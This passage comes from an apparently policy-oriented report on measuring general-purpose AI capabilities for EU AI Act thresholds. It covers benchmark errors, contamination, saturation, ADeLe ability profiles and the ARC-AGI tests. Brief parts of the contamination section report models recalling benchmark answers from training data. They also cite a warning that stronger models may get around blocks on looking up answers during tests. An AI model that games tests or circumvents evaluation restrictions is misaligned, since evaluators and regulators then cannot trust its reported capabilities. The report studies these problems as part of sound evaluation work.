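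GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems (37.5 per cent) on the original Tier 4. On the corrected set, it solved 24 of 41 (58.5 per cent), according to Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter. Chance may explain a little of the difference, but the model's abilities had not changed.

Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, and outsiders can't easily check the corrections because it has published only 12 of the problems. More expert review is the usual remedy for benchmark errors, but it is expensive. OpenAI needed several rounds of review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified. AI reviewers are making this work cheaper, though a regulator might hesitate to use one company's models to choose which questions count when scoring another's.

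### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code. If that material includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may be able to recall an answer without working it out. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to this problem because the faulty code, the accepted repairs and the projects' release notes are all public.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1. Contamination helped GPT-5.2 pass a faulty task that an equally skilled model without that information would probably have failed.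 The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, more than the gap of about five points between the leading models in Buntz's comparison of December 2025.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task, the accepted repair and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model judged how much specific detail the questioned model revealed, and a further check removed cases in which GPT-5 had leaked the answer in its questions. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced text from the task description and the repair, with the correct line numbers.

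This is good evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the material. OpenAI published examples but didn't estimate how many points contamination adds to each model's score, which a regulator would need to know to compare two models. A contaminated benchmark could still rank models correctly if every developer's training data were contaminated to the same degree, but nobody outside the companies can verify this.

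A model with internet access can also find the answer during the test. When the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran SWE-bench Pro, it blocked access to GitHub, the website that hosts the original repairs. The center warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may still find ways around such restrictions.

The easiest remedy is to mark benchmark files with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data. This works only if developers remove them and nobody copies the questions without the string. A stronger remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a hacking test built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because older ones might have been in the training data. Such a test is out of date by the next training run, and each new edition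 has different questions, which makes scores hard to compare over time.

Benchmark questions stay useful for longer if they are kept private, but someone still has access to them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4 evaluation set, and the other 20 are held back as a check. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't. Epoch AI considers the difference statistically insignificant, and a test with so few problems could easily miss a modest advantage.

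The same report gives an example of a private question whose answer was public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to correct. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. On a private test, a provider that believes a wrong answer key moved its score across the threshold cannot point to the faulty question. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing one set of questions and holding back a second set of equal difficulty. A much better score on the public set would then suggest contamination. However, experts would have to write and check twice as many questions and show that the two sets are equally hard.

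### Saturation and a fixed legal threshold

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent in June 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6 per cent. OpenAI rounds this to 98 per cent and describes it as saturating the test.

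The first two scores come from the original problems and the last two from the corrected set, so some of this rise is an artefact of the corrections. Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 were impossible to get right, even a flawless model would have scored only about 62 per cent on the original set. No model could then have passed a legal threshold of 70 per cent until the corrections came out in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 would have passed it that day.

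Even if a benchmark has no errors, a fixed score is poorly suited to the comparative definition in Article 3. A threshold of 50 per cent on Tier 4, set in 2025, would at first have excluded every model, including the most advanced. By September 2026 it would have included a model that scored barely half as well as the leader.

A relative rule, such as "within ten points of the leader", adjusts as models improve, but it stops working when scores approach 100 per cent. With the leader at 98 per cent, every model above 88 would qualify, and the leader could become far more capable without its score rising more than two points. Raising the threshold to about 95 per cent would not help either, because each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so a single bad question could decide whether a model qualifies.

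The legal procedure for changing the thresholds is slow compared with the rise in benchmark scores. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act on the thresholds, and they can extend that by another three. The best score on Tier 4 rose from 88 to 97.6 per cent in about three months. A delegated act that set out how to choose and replace tests would probably stay useful for longer than one that named a test and a score.

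Harder tests are available. Older reasoning benchmarks used text only, were easy to mark, and set problems that human experts could solve in a few hours but AI could not. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that this combination no longer works and that test-writers must give up at least one of these features. His team photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40 per cent right, while people seemed able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

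Burnham also suggests setting mathematical problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. Such problems can't saturate in the ordinary way, but he accepts that they may not produce a simple accuracy score, which a threshold needs. Longer tasks with hard-to-mark answers need human judges. On Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he and his colleagues say that saturation is less alarming than it seems. That may be right for researchers, who can switch tests whenever they like, but a regulator has to defend the old test until it has legally replaced it.

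### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is perfect and the model has never seen the questions. Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

SWE-bench Verified is supposed to measure whether a model can repair software. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the people who maintain the software would have turned down roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and to merge one is to accept it.) METR adjusted this figure for the fact that maintainers sometimes disagree or change their minds. So if a model passes 60 per cent of the tasks, maintainers might accept its repairs for only about 30 per cent.

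METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. But the finding complicates the audits described above, because the checks reject some good repairs and accept others that nobody would use, so the score could overestimate or underestimate useful work.

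*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 systematic review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined how common such problems are. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, recording how each defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and scored the answers. About half the papers relied on vague or disputed definitions of terms such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

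One example in the review is a set of mathematics questions taken from exams that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles more awkward ones. The review's advice includes defining the ability first, choosing tasks that represent it, and examining the errors models make. Following this advice takes expert time, and abilities such as reasoning have no agreed independent measure against which to check a new test. The review covers conference papers in general, including many whose benchmarks no developer or regulator uses, so its percentages may not hold for the few benchmarks that appear in every model announcement.

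In the same year, Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre published a broader review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, of about 100 studies from the previous decade that criticise benchmarking. Besides contamination and weak construct validity, they found complaints about incentives, since companies use high scores for marketing, and about one-off tests of text that miss how models behave with people and other software. Because they collected criticisms, their review can't show how often benchmarks work well. The review is still notable because the Commission's own science service published it in the same year as its proposal for a basket of benchmarks.

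### Abilities that common benchmarks leave out

Some abilities hardly appear in the usual tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, lists capabilities relevant to systemic risk, including offensive hacking, evading human oversight and automating AI research. It also lists autonomy, learning new tasks and using tools, which are criteria in Annex XIII too. The Code lists propensities separately, such as a tendency to state falsehoods as fact.

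Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much of six benchmarks bears on these lists. They collected 194,955 questions from tests of general knowledge, common sense, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions according to the Code's categories. The researchers used this sample to validate labelling by a language model, then used the model to label the whole collection.

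On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to present false or invented information as true) and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. The remaining 7 per cent or so concerned any other propensity or any capability on the list, and none concerned evading oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Using a model to label questions is defensible at this scale, but it makes some of the figures less reliable. The 61.6 per cent may depend heavily on how the model applied the hallucination category, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, and almost any such question could therefore count as a test of hallucination. The sample checked by humans is also too small to validate the rare categories. If 0.5 per cent of the questions dealt with hacking, a sample of 597 would contain about three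 of them, too few to tell how often the model misses such questions.

The paper also counts 115,700 MMLU questions in the collection, but MMLU, the older version of the knowledge test in the JRC basket, has only about 16,000. The larger number matches the total number of questions in the files that people download with MMLU, most of them practice questions from other tests.

The zeros are still believable, because nobody would expect a common-sense quiz to test self-replication. But they mainly reflect which benchmarks the researchers picked. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests as having little direct relevance to safety, yet coding ability is plainly relevant to hacking and to automated AI research, and the JRC basket includes a test of machine-learning engineering. The study is good evidence that a regulator can't learn much about the capabilities in the Code from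 quizzes of knowledge and common sense, but it is weaker evidence about public benchmarks as a whole. Measuring the capabilities these quizzes miss takes specialised tests, and for subjects like biological weapons the questions can be too dangerous to publish.

### Do these faults matter if the rankings hold?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem the "evaluation gap". Its 2026 edition warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

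One reply is that the legal test only compares models, so a benchmark that understates every model by 20 points could still rank them correctly. Epoch AI's findings on the FrontierMath correction support this, since scores rose across the board after the audit but the ranking of models stayed similar. The strong common dimension in Epoch AI's benchmark data also supports it.

This works better for some faults than for others. A wrong answer key usually affects all models alike, but contamination depends on what each developer put into its training data, so it could raise one model's score above another's.

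The subject a regulator tests can also change which model ranks first. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Applying a threshold also requires knowing how far apart models are, which a ranking doesn't show. On public leaderboards, the top coding models often look close together. On Datacurve's DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70 per cent and its nearest competitor was sixteen points behind. That competitor might well count as matching GPT-5.5 on a public leaderboard but not on DeepSWE, even if both ranked the two models in the same order.

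## How is the breadth of a model's abilities measured?

Testing a model in many subjects makes the assessment depend less on the choice of any one subject. Annex XIII has a criterion for breadth, the number of tasks that a model can do without additional training. Testers can easily apply the condition about training by using the model as the developer supplies it. Counting the tasks is much harder because tasks have no natural unit.

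In ADeLe, a large test collection, the number of tasks depends on what counts as one. According to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), the collection contains 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Those benchmarks come from nine parent collections, and MMLU-Pro supplies 14 of the 63 tasks because the researchers count each of its subjects separately. A model that did well on everything could have done 9, 20 or 63 tasks, or about 16,000 if every question is a task. A provider could also raise the number by splitting physics into mechanics and optics.

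Adding more tests also provides little new information when their scores are strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks ranging from scientific coding to following instructions. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. A standard formula estimates how many unrelated tests a set of n correlated tests is equivalent to: n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation. With r at 0.79, twelve tests are equivalent to about 1.2 unrelated ones, and a hundred to about 1.3. Models can still do many different things, but once a few tests have shown which models are stronger, more tests of the same sort will mostly produce the same ranking.

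### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

The main alternative to counting is an ability profile, which gives a model a separate level for each of several abilities. To build one, testers need to know which abilities each question requires. A question about drug doses may call for medical knowledge, arithmetic and careful reading, and testers can't tell from a wrong answer which of these the model lacked.

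*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, addresses this with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method that rates the demands of each question before scoring the model. The first version, released under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), has fuller tables of results.

The method uses 18 rubrics, which are marking guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more" and gives three example questions for every level. The levels correspond roughly to powers of ten, so a group of a thousand people would very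 probably include someone who could answer a level 3 question.

The same question can rate high on one scale and low on another. In a puzzle from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might be rated level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o gave nearly 290,000 marks to 16,108 questions. Five people also marked a sample and settled on a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models the researchers then tested, and the method predicted its results better than any other model's. Its role as marker may not be the reason, because two rival methods that didn't use the marks also predicted GPT-4o's results best.

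The researchers then ran each model on all the questions and drew a curve for every scale. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions at each demand level that made no higher demand on any other scale, so that difficulty with logic would not lower a model's score for scientific knowledge. They plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

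For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 natural science questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model should therefore get about half the questions right at a demand of 4.3, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones. One of Zhou and colleagues' predictors uses the same S-shaped formula as the Epoch index, with a slope of 1 and the question's demand in place of the benchmark's difficulty. With this formula, an ability of 4.3 gives a 79 per cent chance of a correct answer at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5.

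An ability measured this way does not change when somebody adds hard questions to the test. Llama's average on those 3,785 questions was 62 per cent. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tester repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3. The measured ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the weights from a principal component analysis.

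The method is weakest at the top of the scale, where a regulator looking for high-impact capabilities would need it most. The collection has no separate levels above 5, yet OpenAI's o1 scores above 5 on several scales. To draw the curve that far, Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. The figures for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on this assumption. Since o1 already answered 84 per cent of the collection correctly, today's leading models would probably get even fewer questions wrong, which would make their levels harder to estimate. Researchers could write new questions at levels 7 or 8 without changing the scale.

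### What the tests of 15 models showed

Many benchmarks required abilities that their designers didn't intend to test. The civil service examination in the collection is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require a good deal of knowledge and comprehension. Three benchmarks on reasoning about time had questions on the right subject, but the range of difficulty was so narrow that the scores hardly separated good models from very good ones. Hardly any benchmark required much spatial reasoning or understanding of other people, so a count of passed benchmarks would miss a weakness in either.

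The models' abilities were uneven in ways that made sense. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and inferring what people think. The last result rests on only about 300 questions. DeepSeek's distilled models, small models trained on a larger model's answers, reasoned well for their size but had less knowledge.

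The researchers also tested whether the marks could predict success on individual questions. For each model, they trained a predictor that uses a question's 18 marks, plus a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random estimates score 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

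ADeLe's predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks from the training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. ADeLe's results are respectable for predictions based on 19 numbers that a person can read and understand, but the drop to 0.75 matters to a regulator who wants to know how a model will do on work unlike anything in the collection.

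Fernando Martínez-Plumed, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* that the method predicts success on new tasks with "around 90% accuracy". Accuracy is a less demanding measure than AUROC when a model is strong. For example, a prediction that o1 would answer every question correctly would have been right 84 per cent of the time.

In further tests in the Nature version, predictors given only three facts about each question (how unusual it is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess) still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Success on existing benchmarks therefore depends quite heavily on things that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge. Predictors given the six most useful of the 19 numbers reached 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on withheld benchmarks, almost as good as with all 19.

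Zhou and colleagues advise against fixing on a short list of scales, because the most informative scales differ between families of models. For example, logical reasoning was the second most informative scale for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's distilled models.

### Four domains and a pass mark

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the six JRC studies, proposes a way for a regulator to turn a profile into a decision. It is meant for deciding whether a model is general-purpose under Article 3(63), not whether it has high-impact capabilities. All four authors also worked on ADeLe, so their use of it isn't an independent endorsement.

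They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and keep four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The four leave out planning, social reasoning and fields of knowledge, and they accept that other choices would be defensible. They would also like to check the demand levels against real people, so that about one person in a thousand could answer a level-3 question. This is practical at the lower levels, but confirming a level-5 question directly would take about 100,000 people, so the upper levels would have to rest on extrapolation and expert judgement.

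The next step is to combine the four levels, and the choice of average can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model has levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the pass mark is 3.

- The arithmetic mean is (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.25, so the model passes.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 4 × 1, or 2.83, so it fails.
- The harmonic mean is 4 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1), or 2.29, so it fails by more.

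The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A model at level 4 in three of four domains would average 3 even if its level in the fourth were zero. To reach 3 on the geometric mean, it would need a level of at least 1.27 in the fourth domain, and on the harmonic mean at least 1.71.

Which average is fairer depends on how abilities combine in real work. If a task needs all four, a model that lacks one will fail however good it is at the rest, which favours the stricter averages. A little evidence comes from ADeLe, where Zhou and colleagues predicted success on each question by averaging a model's chances across the scales. The version that worked best lay between the geometric and arithmetic means, but the differences were small, with AUROC values of 0.74 to 0.76.

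In practice, the choice of mean hardly affected the results for the models that Burden and colleagues examined. The table shows some of these results alongside those for the invented model.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model (4, 4, 4, 1) | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.29 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
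| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

The three means are close together because none of the real models has a gap like the invented model's. Burden and colleagues tried 17 pass marks, from 1 to 5 in steps of a quarter, and switching between the means would not have changed the result for any of the 15 models at any pass mark. They therefore suggest that the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, may be good enough.

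The pass mark matters far more. Eight of the 15 models qualify at any pass mark from 3.0 to 3.5, but only four qualify at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. The paper suggests that 4.0 captures the models that experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in the paper's table and would fail, while the small distilled model from DeepSeek would pass. The choice of domains probably helps explain this, because distilled models are weakest in knowledge, which none of the four domains tests directly.

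A regulator could instead set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes. The invented model passes in three domains out of four, so it qualifies under a rule of "at least three" but not under a rule of "all four". Such rules are more sensitive than averages when a model's levels are close to the pass mark. A model with levels of 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 2.9 has a mean of about 3.05 on all three formulas, but it fails the "all four" rule because one level is a tenth below the mark. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three passes out of four as one possibility, since even the best models have an occasional blind spot. In their tests, small changes in the number of required passes changed whether several models qualified.

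Under a strict rule, more models would also fail to qualify as general-purpose, and their providers would then have none of the duties on general-purpose models, including the heavier ones for systemic risk. The harmonic mean would exempt the invented model because of its one weakness, even though the model is strong in three domains.

An authority could adapt the framework to high-impact capabilities by replacing the fixed pass mark with the level of the leading models in each domain. It would then have to decide in how many domains a model must reach that level, because Article 3 does not specify a number.

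### One ability or many?

Measuring abilities separately is worthwhile only if a model can be strong in one and weak in another, and researchers disagree about whether that is so. Those who defend a single score, such as the Epoch index, can point out that it predicts well and needs little new testing, because it can draw on results that developers and testers have already published. ADeLe needs a model's answers to 16,108 questions, or to 6,179 in a shorter version recommended for use during development.

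Zhou and colleagues object that a single total score combines questions with quite different demands, so two models with the same score may fail at different things. They also argue that the statistical evidence for a single ability depends on which models researchers include. That evidence comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. An early study of 29 models found three such abilities, while a later study of 591 models found one general ability. Zhou and colleagues think the two studies most likely disagree because they sampled different models.

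The two results may be closer than they look. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the largest of the three factors in the early study had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at the others.

Recent work mostly finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that his benchmarks shared. Both analyses used data from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. One factor dominated however Zhu sampled the models, but its share rose to 90 per cent when he kept only one configuration of each, which supports the complaint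 about sampling.

A much smaller study, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), also found a single factor, in 19 models. Yet it reports almost no correlation (0.04) between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. This result may well be due to chance, because the study includes correlations based on as few as five models.

Zhu's main contribution is a second kind of test. He withheld each of four benchmarks in turn and tried to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven. The four are meant to resemble paid professional work or the work of agents. A plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation in the withheld ones. Three factors explained 81 per cent, a small but statistically clear improvement. The average did better than the three factors when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. A single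 score therefore explains most of the variation in these benchmarks, but it probably leaves out some relevant information.

The JRC study's results on how evenly models perform across the four domains also support using a single score, even though they come from ADeLe's own data. If models had large gaps between domains, the harmonic mean of their scores would be well below the arithmetic mean, but it isn't.

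Part of the apparent unity, however, comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two tests will rank a 2026 model above one from 2024. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor. When he removed its effect, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. A fall would matter for Article 3, which compares a new model with the current leaders, because a single score may miss more among models released within a few months of each other than across the whole history of the field.

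A regulator needs to know which of two models is more capable at a kind of work that nobody has tested, and neither side has yet run the most useful test of whether its method can predict this. Zhu withheld the four work-related benchmarks only one at a time, and he acknowledges that withholding all four at once would have been a sharper test. The ADeLe study withheld whole benchmarks, but it predicted which questions a given model would get right rather than comparing models.

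To test whether profiles predict performance better than single scores, researchers could choose pairs of recent models with nearly equal single scores but clearly different profiles. They would use the profiles to predict which model in each pair will do better on a set of new tasks, record the predictions, and then run the tasks. In a hundred independent comparisons, guessing would usually be right 40 to 60 times. If the predictions were right 70 times, the profiles would be worth the extra effort. If they were right 52 times, a single score would be enough for most purposes.

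The pairs should include models trained heavily for one field, because nearly all the evidence for a single factor comes from models built to be good at everything.

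## How is a model's ability to learn new tasks measured?

A model might pass every test of breadth because its training covered everything in them. Annex XIII has a separate criterion for adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks. Testers need tasks that the training did not cover to measure this adaptability.

"Learning" could mean several things. A model can learn from examples in its prompt, as when it is shown five letters sorted by an office's own filing scheme and then sorts a sixth. It can learn by acting, for instance by pressing the buttons of an unfamiliar program until it works out what they do. Or a developer can train it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The first two kinds of learning don't change the weights, and what the model learned is lost when the session ends unless the scaffold keeps a record. The Act doesn't specify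 which kind of learning it means, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

The best-known tests of learning from examples and learning by acting are the ARC-AGI series. They originate in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet that proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires skills rather than how well it does at any particular task. If two programs play a board game equally well, but one has practised for a hundred games and the other for ten million, a benchmark of playing strength gives them the same score. By Chollet's standard, the first is more intelligent.

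This standard is fair only if the solvers start with similar knowledge. The ARC-AGI tests therefore avoid language and facts about the world. They rely instead on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, or a basic sense of symmetry and of inside and outside.

### Learning from examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three tests in the series. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 squares by 30. A hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape and flip it", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. People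 take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for longer than most benchmarks do. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5 per cent through test-time training, which means briefly training a model on each task's examples during the test. This uses further training to learn from examples, so the kinds of learning overlap. Models that reason at length before answering began to do well in late 2024, while language models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

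Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster, from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 95.0 per cent in September 2026. The later figure comes from OpenAI's own table for GPT-6 Astra.

The foundation doubts that scores like this reflect learning alone. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles in the training data, the private tasks may resemble some of them even if none is identical. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC and no key to the colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code. Gemini's training data therefore probably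 included ARC material, though the transcript can't show how much it helped.

### Learning by acting: ARC-AGI-3

Partly in response, the foundation changed the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. A model learns little more from the standard prompt than that it is playing a game and should try to win. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on any square. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later ones require combining what the solver learned in earlier ones.

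The games wait for the player's move, so quick reactions don't matter. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration and kept 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions the solver needs, including those it spends on finding out how the game works. For each completed level, the score is

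(h / a)²

where a is the solver's number of actions and h is the human baseline. A solver that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text gives a maximum of 115, and the scoring formula in *VISTA* (2026), a study that used the official scorer, agrees with the text.

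Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15, and a solver's score for a game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it has finished. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67 per cent. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. A score therefore isn't the share of games a model won, because a model could finish every game and get 64 per cent if it took a quarter more actions than the baseline.

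Counting actions penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people, but it ignores the reasoning between actions. A model can write thousands of words before each key press without lowering its score. This omission is defensible because Chollet's idea of efficiency concerns how much experience a system needs, but a regulator might still care that the learning took a lot of computation.

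### What the human results mean

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but an ordinary person could well fail at several. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, and for many games six or more did.

The baseline is also more demanding than an average. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes a result from around the middle, for example the third best of four or five. A model that scores 100 per cent therefore needs about as many actions as a typical successful player, who is probably better than a typical player.

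The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to be solvable in about 20. The benchmark tests how fast a solver picks up a small set of rules, so it is weaker evidence about learning that takes a person weeks, such as getting to know a new job.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the private games for commercial models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. This harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up and lets it carry its own notes from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which had memory features designed by OpenAI.

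Even on the standard harness, Astra's score varied widely with its reasoning setting. It scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 per cent at the low setting and 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra did better with reasoning off than at the low setting. The best run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if Astra played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

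In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This is unconfirmed, and the score can be compared with the earlier 62.7 per cent only if it comes from the standard harness.

### Wider adaptability or practice with the format?

ARC Prize considers Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also admits that it was wrong to expect models to need many more actions than people even when they won. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently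 as a person.

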